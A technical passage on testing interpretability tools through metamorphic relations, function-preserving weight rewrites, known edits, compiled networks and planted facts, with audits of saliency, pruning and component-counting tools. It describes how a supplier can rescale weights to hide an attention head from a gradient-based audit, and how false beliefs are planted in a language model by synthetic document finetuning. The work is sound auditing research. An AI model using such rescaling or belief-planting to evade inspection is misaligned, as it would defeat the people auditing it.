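The two methods whose results change use 0 as the baseline, the value that means a feature is absent. After the shift, a feature that was 0 is 4. If the tester shifts the data but not the baseline, the two results measure different things, so the fault may lie in the test. The tester has to decide beforehand which value means "absent" and shift it with the data.

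Software testers have also written metamorphic relations for saliency maps. In 2022 one group inserted or deleted an object near the main one, or simplified the background, and required the map to stay the same. They tested seven methods on 877,324 altered images, and Grad-CAM did best. This relation is less reliable than the constant shift, because the network may use the background. If it recognises boats partly by the water, a faithful map should change if the water changes.

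Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, avoided this problem by using networks that are symmetric by design. One network classifies heartbeat recordings and gives the same answer when the start of a recording is moved to the end. Shifting a recording this way should shift its saliency scores by the same amount (equivariance) but leave the list of training examples that most influenced the answer unchanged (invariance). For each method, they averaged the similarity between the actual and expected explanations over the possible shifts, so a perfect method scores 1. They ran similar tests on graphs, three-dimensional point clouds, film reviews and images.

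Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, two attribution methods that use random baselines, did not reliably pass. Shifting a recording changes how it lines up with a random baseline, but not with an all-zero one, which is the same after any shift. Crabbé and van der Schaar's first guideline is therefore to choose a baseline that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Methods that find influential training examples from the network's loss always passed, because the loss depends only on the output. Methods that use internal activations passed only at layers where the symmetry leaves the activations unchanged.

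They also describe how to make any report invariant by running the tool on every shifted copy of the input and averaging the results. This can improve a good tool, but it makes the test useless as a check, because an averaged report passes by construction even if the individual reports were nonsense.

The most useful result for a tester is about networks that are only nearly symmetric. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed one image classifier through training and found that its predictions stayed almost the same when they rotated or reflected an image, but its gradients stopped rotating or reflecting with the image. A gradient-based tool fails a test that expects its output to move with the image, even though it may be reporting the gradients correctly. Exact rewrites of the weights avoid this ambiguity because they don't change the function the network computes, so its gradients with respect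 to the image stay the same too.

### Ranking attention heads by gradient

Some software ranks attention heads by the size of their weight gradients to decide which parts of a network to prune (delete to make it smaller and faster). Multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant can change this ranking, so Kim tested how much the ranking changes in trained networks.

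The main experiment consisted of 66 audits of text classifiers that others had fine-tuned from four language models (BERT and three relatives). Each audit tested one rewrite on one layer with 12 heads. The rewrite scaled either queries against keys or values against output weights, by factors that ranged from 0.125 for one head to 10 for another. Kim first checked that the rewrite left every prediction unchanged, then computed the gradients on 128 examples and compared the three top-ranked heads before and after the rewrite.

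The median overlap was one head in three, the same as for two random choices of three heads from twelve. The factors varied so widely that they mostly determined the ranking after the rewrite. Overlap was higher with narrower ranges. On DistilBERT, the smallest of the four models, the mean overlap was 51% with the full range, 61% with factors between 0.25 and 4, and 79% with factors between 0.5 and 2.

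To see whether this affects a pruned network, Kim ranked all of a network's heads together and removed the bottom 15%. The largest effect in 14 such audits was in a version of ELECTRA that judges whether film reviews are positive. It has 144 heads and was 95.18% accurate before pruning.

| | Original weights | Rewritten weights |
|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 22 | 22 |
| Heads removed in both cases | 18 | 18 |
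| Heads left in the final layer | None | Two |
| Accuracy after pruning | 50.92% | 94.84% |

In this case, using the ranking from the original weights meant removing every head in the final layer, which left the network performing at about chance. Using the ranking from the rewritten weights kept two of those heads, and the network lost almost no accuracy. The better result was luck, because the scaling factors were not chosen to improve the ranking.

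This is the most extreme case, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. It also shows that overlap alone can be a misleading measure of disagreement. The two sets of removed heads shared 18 of 26 heads, the closest agreement in any of the 14 audits, but removing them produced the largest difference in accuracy. On another model that judges film reviews, rewrites changed which heads were removed but moved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

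The failures the audit found concern the raw size of weight gradients, not gradient-based pruning in general. Kim notes that one well-known method attaches a multiplier to each head and measures how fast the loss changes with that multiplier. These rewrites don't change a head's contribution, so they don't change this rate either. Some other methods multiply each weight by its gradient, which cancels the scaling.

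### Why any ranking is possible

Kim proves that any ranking of heads is possible. The proof uses the formula for a head's squared score, a/c² + bc², where a and b are the squared sizes of the head's query and key gradients and c is the factor that multiplies its queries. The theorem requires a separate factor for each head and query and key gradients that are both nonzero.

The second term grows without limit as c increases, and the first does so as c approaches 0. The score is lowest, at 2√(ab), where the two terms are equal. Because the score is continuous in c, it takes every value from that minimum upwards.

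The tester can therefore pick a number above every head's minimum, assign each head a target above that number in whatever order is wanted, and solve for c. Here are three heads whose squared scores begin at 2, 8 and 18, which ranks head C first:

| Head | a and b | Squared score before | Target | Factor c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 2 | 22 | 4.69 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 8 | 21 | 2.25 |
| C | 9 and 9 | 18 | 20 | 1.26 |

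After the rewrite head A comes first and head C last, and the network computes exactly what it did before.

Kim applied this construction to a layer of DistilBERT and reversed the order of all 12 heads, with factors ranging from 0.159 to 4.53. No prediction changed, and no logit changed by more than 0.000008.

This matters more when the recipient doesn't trust the network's supplier. A supplier who knows that the recipient will inspect only the top-ranked heads can choose factors that move a particular head to the bottom of the ranking. Testing the network's behaviour would not reveal this, because the factors don't change it.

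### Removing the dependence on scale

Two of the remedies are scores that the scaling cannot change. The most direct is the effect on the output of removing each head, but measuring it requires running the network again for every head. The other, the size of each weight matrix multiplied by the size of its gradient, takes less computation.

The third remedy, *canonical balancing*, rescales each pair of matrices to equal size before computing gradients. If the query weights have size 8 and the key weights size 2, balancing makes both 4. If someone had rescaled them to 80 and 0.2 first, balancing would still make both 4, because the product of the sizes is 16 either way. All equivalent scalings of a head therefore lead to the same balanced head, and a recipient can apply an existing gradient score to it without modifying the score.

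All three remedies selected the same top three heads before and after the rewrite in all 66 audits. The algebra guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that Kim implemented the remedies correctly. It doesn't show that the selected heads are the important ones.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) stores a change to a weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices, and some software ranks the components of this product, each a column of B paired with a row of A. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Besides rescaling the components, this can mix them, so the same product can be split into different components, much as 5 can be split into 3 + 2 or 103 − 98. Kim proves that deleting the component at a given index can have an arbitrarily large effect on the product, depending on G.

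Balancing cannot fix this because there is no longer a fixed set of components to balance. Kim instead scores the whole product by the size of its gradient in the directions that adapters of the same rank can follow. That score is the same for every G, but it can't rank the components.

### Counting the components of a representation

Karasan audited a tool that reports how many directions of variation stand out in a network's activations. The tool takes a table with one row per token of a text and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. The table's *covariance matrix* has the variance of each column on its diagonal and the covariances between columns elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much the data varies along each of the table's main directions.

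Some variation along every direction is due to chance, so the tool needs something to compare the eigenvalues with. It uses *parallel analysis*:

1. Shuffle every column independently, which keeps the column's values but breaks its relation to the other columns.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table.
3. Repeat this 50 times, and take the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, the second largest, and so on.
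4. Count the real eigenvalues from the largest down, and stop at the first that doesn't exceed its percentile.

The flaw arises because shuffling leaves each column's variance unchanged but makes the covariances average to zero, so the shuffled table's covariance matrix is, on average, the diagonal of the original one. Rotating the residual stream changes that diagonal but not the original matrix's eigenvalues.

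Suppose there are only two coordinates and a great many tokens:

| | Before rotation | After rotation by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of the two columns | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Covariance between them | 0 | 4 |
| Eigenvalues of the real table | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| Typical eigenvalues after shuffling | About 9 and 1 | About 5 and 5 |
| Components counted | 0 | 1 |

Before the rotation, the largest eigenvalue is 9, and one column also has a variance of 9. Shuffling can't reduce that variance, so the real eigenvalue never exceeds the shuffled one and the tool doesn't count a component. After the rotation, the real eigenvalue is still 9, but the shuffled one is about 5, so the tool counts a component.

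A better shuffle would not help, because Karasan proves that no procedure that uses only the table can keep every column's values, follow every rotation and also remove the covariances. A rotation can turn any direction into a column, so a procedure that keeps the columns' values under every rotation has to keep the distribution of values along every direction. Together, those distributions determine the joint distribution of the points, including its covariances. The proof needs the full set of rotations, which models with RMSNorm allow. For LayerNorm, which allows fewer, Karasan constructs a separate example in which the count changes from 0 to 1.

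The experiment used five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights and questions from three datasets. Each question came with one text that contained the evidence for the answer and one that did not. The tool counted the components of a text's activations, measured how much of the answer's activations lay along those components, and used this score to classify the text as containing the evidence or not. Karasan set the decision threshold on 20 questions and tested it on 50 others, with five rotations per model. This gave 75 comparisons of 100 texts each.

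In the median comparison, rotation changed the count for 79% of texts and the final decision for 26%. The typical count was 39 components, and counts usually changed by only a few. Because the tool shuffles at random, Karasan also reran it with new random seeds and no rotation on the four models with RMSNorm. This changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the 1,200 decisions. The control used only one new seed per text, but random shuffling is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

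The 26% partly reflects the fixed threshold. Karasan did not reset it after the rotation, so a general rise or fall in the scores would change decisions even if the texts stayed in the same order. Recalibrating could correct that. But rotation also reversed the order of a question's two texts in 10% of cases at the median, which a new threshold would not fix.

It is also less certain that the changing diagonal causes these decision changes. The complete tool first rescales every column to the same variance, which makes the diagonal constant in all coordinates. Rescaling before a rotation gives a different result from rescaling after it, so this step can also change the real eigenvalues. Karasan isolated the diagonal by leaving out the rescaling and only subtracting each column's average. The eigenvalues then stayed the same apart from rounding, and 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed. This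 is strong evidence that the diagonal affects the counts, but the complete tool's decisions may have changed for some other reason.

Two alternative scores avoid shuffling. One keeps the fewest main directions that account for 90% of the variation, and the other uses all of them but gives the weaker ones less weight. Rotation changed these scores by less than 0.0000001. Both recognised evidence about as well as the original tool. Karasan measured this by how often a score ranks a text with evidence above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The medians were 0.697 and 0.712 for the alternatives and 0.703 for the original. None of the three did much better than the probability the model gave the answer, which scored 0.689.

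### How often the coordinates matter in practice

These failures show that the reports depend on a choice of coordinates that the network's function does not determine. But a tool that fails may still work well in the coordinates people normally use. Karasan's original tool, for example, had some success at recognising evidence, even though its decisions changed under rotation.

Kim's iterative pruning experiment gives a similar result for heads. The model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and its accuracy was 91.18% before pruning. Kim removed 28 of its 144 heads over four rounds, recomputing the ranking each time.

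| Heads removed | Accuracy with original weights | With rewritten weights | With balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those ranked least important | 89.22% | 89.95% | 88.24% |
| Those ranked most important | 68.63% | 82.11% | 68.63% |

A good ranking should produce low accuracy in the bottom row, because removing important heads should hurt performance. The ranking from the original weights did better than the one from the rewritten weights and as well as the one from the balanced weights. The equal accuracies don't show that the same heads were removed, and this is one model on one task. Still, the raw gradient ranking was informative about this network as trained.

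The weight these failures deserve therefore depends on how far ordinary networks are from balanced. The eight public models Kim measured were close, as balancing them would change a gradient's size by at most about a fifth. The mildest test used factors from 0.5 to 2, which can halve or double a gradient's size. Three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on one model left its typical imbalance unchanged to three decimal places.

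Contrary to Kim's advice, a decision that changes in the mildest test doesn't necessarily change under variation of the size found in ordinary models, because the test covers a much wider range than those models do. A direct test would compare the heads chosen from each public model as downloaded with those chosen after balancing it.

The other argument for taking the failures seriously is that compression software routinely rewrites networks. Kim cites one method that evens out the weights of adjacent layers, another that moves scale from activations into weights, and a third that rotates the residual stream before deleting parts of it. But Kim's audits didn't rank the heads after running any of these methods. The rotation by itself could not reorder them, since it leaves the size of every weight gradient unchanged. The rescaling methods might, though the audits don't show by how much.

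Rotation is a more immediate problem for a tool that counts components. Karasan points out that two recent compression methods build rotations into the residual stream, and this kind of rewrite changed the tool's decisions. The tool could produce different results for the same text on a published model and a rotated copy, although the two models behave identically.

For an unmodified network from a trusted source, it may be enough to state the coordinates with the report and keep them fixed. If the network has passed through compression software or comes from a supplier with something to hide, the recipient should first balance the weights or use a score that equivalent rewrites cannot change. Balancing needs no extra gradient computations, so there is little reason to skip it in either case.

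## Changing a network in a known way

A tool that printed "every part of this network matters equally" for any network would pass every test that rewrites a network without changing what it computes. Its report never changes and contains nothing that should be renumbered or rotated to match the rewritten network. To catch such a tool, the tester has to change what the network computes and check that the report changes too.

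A *known edit* is a deliberate change to a network, where the tester knows in advance what effect the change will have on the mechanism. The metamorphic relation specifies how the reports on the original and edited networks should differ.

| Edit | What should happen to the report |
|---|---|
| Destroy the weights by replacing them with random numbers | It no longer describes what the network had learned |
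| Remove a component, for example by setting a head's output weights to zero | The component drops out |
| Insert a mechanism that the tester designed | The mechanism appears |
| Change something that the behaviour doesn't use | The report on that behaviour stays the same |

Destroying the weights is the easiest of these edits, but the test only requires the report to change, so a tool that prints random numbers passes. Inserting a mechanism is a stricter test because the tester knows what should appear in the report. After an unrelated change, the report should stay the same, so a tool that prints random numbers fails.

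It can be hard to find an unrelated change in a language model, because all the layers share the residual stream. One safe place is the end of the network. Suppose the tool explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". The tester can alter the weights that produce the logit for "Paris", as long as "Paris" doesn't occur in the text, because some models use the same weights to read a word and to predict it. The logits for "Mary" and "John" stay the same, so the explanation should too. This edit doesn't suit a tool that explains probabilities, because probabilities must add up to 1, so those of "Mary" and "John" change.

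### Destroying the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that highlights sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector never uses the network, so it can't explain what the network does. Its output can still look convincing because edges often outline the object that the network recognises.

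"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compares each new saliency map with the original. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. The network trained on shuffled labels memorised the labels of more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A method that reports what a network has learned should produce different maps in both tests.

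Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient backwards through the network, but sets negative values to 0 at each ReLU.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Both methods multiply by the input, which stays the same when the weights change. Here is a made-up image with four pixels, two of them black:

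| Pixel value | Gradient, trained | Gradient × input, trained | Gradient, random weights | Gradient × input, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | −2 | −16 |
| 9 | −2 | −18 | 1 | 9 |

If we ignore the signs, the third pixel ranks first in both maps, the fourth second and the black pixels last. With the signs, the ranking reverses. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in real maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they began randomising.

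Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can make a good method fail. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else to highlight, so a map for a random network may well highlight the digit, just as a correct map for the trained network does. In that case, similar maps don't show that the method ignores the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ between trained and untrained networks. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that came from a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one, as did plain gradients. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, so it shows that guided backpropagation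 can respond to training but not how reliably it does so.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which sends scores back through the layers by its own rules, beat the gradient methods on a different test. That test blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how quickly the network's prediction weakens. Several members of the group helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check their two explanations for the difference between the two tests' results.

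One explanation is noise. The usual similarity score contains the covariance between two maps, so a method that outputs pure noise gets a nearly perfect test result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are also noisy, which helps them pass.

The other is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can use it, and a faithful map should not highlight it before or after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives activations of 10 and 1 and multiplies each by a random weight from the same normal distribution. When the larger activation's contribution is positive, the smaller activation's contribution is at least as large only about 3% of the time. Many image networks also have *skip connections*, which copy activations past a layer, much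 as a transformer's residual stream does. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should change only a little.

Despite both objections, a tool is still faulty if its report stays the same when a correct report would have to change. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a network with a method that is independent of it, and Binder and colleagues recommend the test as a yes-or-no check. A tester should choose images with several objects, confirm that the randomisation changed the outputs, and not treat a larger change in the map as a better result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied such a check to Distance Explainer, a newer tool that explains why a network represents two items as similar. The tool's maps lost their structure after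 the first randomised layer, whether the randomisation began at the input or the output.

### Planting a fault in the training data

A tester can also control what a network learns by changing its training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When they gave it backgrounds without animals, it told sky from bamboo 97% of the time. This confirmed, before they tested any explanation method, that the network had learned to use the backgrounds.

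They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer. The strict version put all the importance on the background and none on the animal. The relaxed version weighted this by the map the method produced for the background alone. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.70 against the strict version and from 0.78 to 0.98 against the relaxed one. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 against the strict version and 0.98 against the relaxed one.

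Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify the planted background. The strict scores support this for most of the methods, but the relaxed scores are weaker evidence because they partly compare a method with itself. An edge detector would also mark the bamboo in both images. Running each method on the same images with a network trained on mixed backgrounds would be a better control, since a method that responds to the network should shift its scores towards the animal.

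A second planted fault gave a less clear result. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps for the mislabelled images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so these maps are little use for finding mislabelled images. The maps could still be correct, because a network that has memorised the label "bird" for a picture of a dog may still base that label on the dog, and then a correct map would hardly change.

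They also randomised the upper layers of a network that classifies ordinary photographs. Guided backpropagation, some forms of LRP and several related methods again produced almost the same maps as before. Yona and Greenfeld's objection could apply here too, but Adebayo and colleagues also cite a separate proof. Sixt and others proved that, as these methods work back through many layers, their combined calculation approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector, so the map keeps its shape regardless of the values passed back from the upper layers. Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to training and still fail to reveal damage to layers near the output.

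The same study asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
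| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the network with wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the network that relied on the background, and with integrated gradients its median rating was the same as the normal network's. A tool can therefore pass a test on a known edit without helping users find the fault. Any user study needs a comparison group that sees the predictions but not the tool's report, or it may credit the tool with what people worked out from the predictions.

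### Compiling a network from a program

Planted data determine roughly what a network learns, but not which of its parts compute it. A tester who needs to know which parts do can build the weights from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns an instruction that works on each position separately into an MLP block, and one that selects positions and averages their values into an attention head.

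Their main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "xacx" it works like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| First MLP: is it x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer: average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network always begins with an attention layer and ends with an MLP, but neither does anything in this program. A circuit-discovery tool should therefore identify only the first MLP and the second attention layer. The compiler stores each variable in its own coordinates of the 14-coordinate residual stream, so the tester also knows where each intermediate result is.

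Such a network supplies a test oracle for the interpretability tool, provided that the program is correct. Programs written by a language model need careful checking. For *TracrBench* (2024), a dataset of compiled networks, researchers had a model write RASP programs and then checked them by machine and by hand. They kept 49 and wrote the rest of the dataset's programs themselves. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the dataset has 121 programs, so the model wrote about 40% of them.

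A more serious weakness is that compiled networks are unrealistically simple. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that no two features share a direction. A crude program that listed every component with nonzero weights would identify the circuit in the example above, but in an ordinary network it would list everything. So although failure on a compiled network is a bad sign for a tool, success is only weak evidence that it will work on a trained one.

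### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried to combine a known circuit with realistic weights. They used a compiled network as the design, assigned each of its components to a component of a new, larger network, and trained the larger network to match the design.

A network trained only to match the output could compute it in another way. The training therefore uses *interchange interventions*, which replace a component's activations with those from another input, as circuit-discovery tools do. The program makes the same replacement in the corresponding component of the design, and training penalises any difference between the two outputs.

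An earlier version of this training intervened only on components that belonged to the circuit, which left a loophole. Suppose the design computes 3x + 2 in a single component, and the new network adds up three components:

a = 3x + 2, b = x, c = −x.

The output is always right because b and c cancel. For x = 1, it is 5. Replacing a with its value for x = 4 changes the output to 14, as the design requires. But replacing b with its value for x = 4 changes the output to 8, even though b is supposed to play no part. The benchmark would therefore mark a tool wrong for correctly reporting b.

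Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also intervening on components outside the circuit and penalising any change in the output. They trained the network until it gave the required output for every intervention on a validation set, inside or outside the circuit. In separate checks, components outside the circuit had much smaller effects than under the earlier method, which left some with large effects. Of the benchmark's 86 networks, one implements a simplified version of the circuit that completes "Mary and John" sentences, and the others come from compiled programs.

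They used 16 of the networks to compare five circuit-discovery tools. ACDC, which tests connections one by one and discards those whose replacement barely affects the output, did clearly better than a method that learns which components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand was much less clear. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient, did poorly, but it did about as well as ACDC when it used integrated gradients. This is probably because a gradient can be zero even when a large change would matter, as in the earlier example of min(a, 1) when a is above 1.

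The known answer has limits. A component outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output. If it always adds 2, replacing its activations with those from another input changes nothing, but setting them to zero lowers the output by 2. A tool that sets components to zero will correctly report that doing so to this component changes the output, even though the component is outside the circuit. The network is also trained only on the kind of inputs the task uses. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, because each network performs a single task and has too few features to make the test meaningful.

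### Planting a fact in a language model

The networks in these benchmarks are tiny. Nobody can write down the whole mechanism of a large language model, so the tester has to add something to an existing model and hope that the addition works as intended.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works for false facts, such as the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They planted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights associated with a fact. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles and other documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

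Asking the model only for the baking temperature would be a weak check, because it might just repeat a phrase. Slocum and colleagues also had it write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They told it that someone had trained it on something false, and had a second model argue with it over four turns.

The direct edits did badly throughout, often changing one aspect of a fact but leaving the rest of the model's answers as they were. Claims given in prompts carried over well to related tasks, but the model dropped them under pressure. The invented documents usually produced a change that passed both kinds of test, except when the claim was absurd. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in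 a text.

If a tester uses a direct edit to change the baking temperature and the tool still reports 350°F inside the model, the test fails, but the tool may be correct. The old fact may still be there and still govern most of the model's answers. The comparison put AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because the researchers had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits. A direct edit may be adequate if the tester expects only a narrow change, such as a different completion of one sentence, and checks for exactly that.

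Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to test whether the planted claims resembled true statements inside the model. A tester evaluating a probe can't verify the edit this way, because the same error could affect both the verification and the result being tested. The tester has to verify the edit through the model's behaviour, or with a method that shares no assumptions with the probe.

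An edit that works can still be unrealistically easy to find. Without the ordinary web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the trained model tended to bring up the planted fact when answering unrelated questions. Even with these precautions, claims that contradicted basic knowledge left internal traces that distinguished them from real knowledge. A tool could detect such traces yet fail to find something a model picked up gradually in ordinary training. Its success rate on planted facts is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate of its success on facts learned in ordinary training.

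Blind tests make the estimate more reliable. In an *auditing game*, one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Some of the models should contain no planted behaviour, so that a team that always reports one is sometimes wrong. Some auditors should work without the tool to show how much it helps, just as a user study needs a group that sees only the predictions.

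### When another part takes over

When a component is removed, the rest of the network may make up for the loss, so removal is not necessarily simpler than insertion. This compensation happened in network A, the earlier example that finds the largest of three numbers by computing m = a + ReLU(b − a) and then m + ReLU(c − m). For two inputs, the table gives the effect of removing network A's first ReLU unit.

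| Input (a, b, c) | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 9), original | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| (2, 5, 9), first unit removed | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| (2, 5, 1), original | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| (2, 5, 1), first unit removed | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The input (2, 5, 1) shows that the edit worked, although someone who checked only (2, 5, 9) would conclude that it had failed. The removed unit should drop out of the report for both inputs. On (2, 5, 9), a correct tool should also report a larger contribution from the second unit, which has gone from 4 to 7. A correct tool would therefore violate a relation that required all other scores to stay the same.

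A tester can avoid this mistake by working out, before running the tool, what the remaining parts will do. This is rarely possible in a large model, so the relation should concern only the removed component. It is also worth measuring whether the removal affects the behaviour on a range of inputs.

### One edit from start to finish

The compiled network that counts the letter x is small enough that a reader can follow a whole test by hand. Suppose a recipient wants to check a tool that produces two reports. The first report scores each token by how much the last output falls when a c replaces that token. The second lists the components the network uses.

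The recipient changes the first MLP so that it writes 1 for the letter a and 0 for x, and leaves everything else the same. The network should now compute the fraction of tokens so far that are a.

A recipient can verify the edit by comparing the two networks' outputs. On "xacx" the original network outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the edited one should output 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The middle two values are the same in both, so only the first and last show whether the network was edited. Testing a few other texts, such as "aaaa" and "xxxx", makes the check stronger.

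**The tester writes down the expected change.** Before the edit, replacing either x with c lowers the last output from 1/2 to 1/4. After the edit, only replacing the a changes the last output, lowering it from 1/4 to 0.

| Part of the report | Original network | Edited network |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the first x | 1/4 | 0 |
| Score for a | 0 | 1/4 |
| Score for c | 0 | 0 |
| Score for the last x | 1/4 | 0 |
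| Components used | First MLP, second attention layer | First MLP, second attention layer |

The edit changes what the first MLP detects but not which components the network uses, so the token scores should change and the list of components should stay the same. A tool that always prints the same report fails because its scores don't change, and a tool that prints random numbers will almost certainly fail because its list of components changes.

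The recipient should run the tool on both networks with the same settings and random seed, as with a rewrite. They should also run it on a saved and reloaded copy of the original network, in case the saving code alone changes the report.

**Read the outcome.** There are four possibilities:

| Did the behaviour change as predicted? | Did the report change as predicted? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
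| Yes | Yes | The tool responded correctly to this edit |
| Yes | No | The tool is wrong, or the recipient worked out the wrong prediction |
| No | No | The edit failed, so the test says nothing about the tool |
| No | Yes | Another part compensated, or the tool reports something that doesn't affect the output |

If the behaviour changes but the report doesn't, the recipient should first confirm that the tool loaded the edited file, then recalculate the expected scores, which takes a few minutes for this network. If the recalculation gives the same expected scores, the tool has a fault.

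The report can also change as predicted when the behaviour doesn't. In a large model, other parts may be compensating for the edit, so the recipient should look for inputs on which the removed or altered part has no substitute. The compiled counter has only one route from input to output, so compensation can't be the reason here. The tool may be reading the stored weights of the first MLP, or the name of the file, instead of analysing what the network does. This is a real possibility when the builder knows which edits to expect. The recipient can guard against it by choosing the letter at random, giving the files meaningless names and withholding the choice from the builder until the reports are finished.

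## Setting thresholds and checking that the tests can fail a bad tool

The network that counts the letter x has exact answers, so its recipient can require a score of exactly 1/4. But many interpretability tools give slightly different results each time they run, because they sample texts, shuffle data or start training from random numbers. If a score falls from 0.72 to 0.70 after a rewrite, the tester can't attribute the drop to the rewrite without knowing how much the score varies when the network stays the same.

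### From a noisy difference to a verdict

Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed *statistical metamorphic testing* in 2007 for programs with random output. Its relations link distributions of outputs instead of single outputs. For example, in a queue simulation, doubling every service time and every gap between arrivals should double the average wait. Two single runs will rarely differ by a factor of exactly two, so the tester runs the program many times with the original times and with the doubled times, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the averages fit the relation.

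For an interpretability tool whose score should survive a rewrite, the procedure is:

1. Run the tool on the original network several times, changing only the random seed.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the scores, s, which measures their spread.
3. Use s to work out how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.
4. Run the tool on the rewritten network and check whether the score has moved by more than that.

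The calculation in step 3 is short, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives it for two single runs. If σ is the true standard deviation of the scores, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If the tester knew σ exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. But an estimate from five runs is rough, so Student's t-distribution replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

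smallest difference that counts = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Chanin used this formula to audit SAEBench, the standard collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Such a benchmark is itself an analysis tool without a test oracle, because nobody knows which features a language model really uses. The audit covered six benchmarks:

- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from the strengths of one or a few features.
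- **sae-probes** does the same on 113 datasets instead of five, and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully.
- **Automated interpretation** has one language model describe a feature from texts that activate it. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts will.
- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** sets the features most important for one class, such as a profession, to zero. It measures how much more this harms a classifier for that class than classifiers for other classes.
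- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the features most associated with gender are set to zero.
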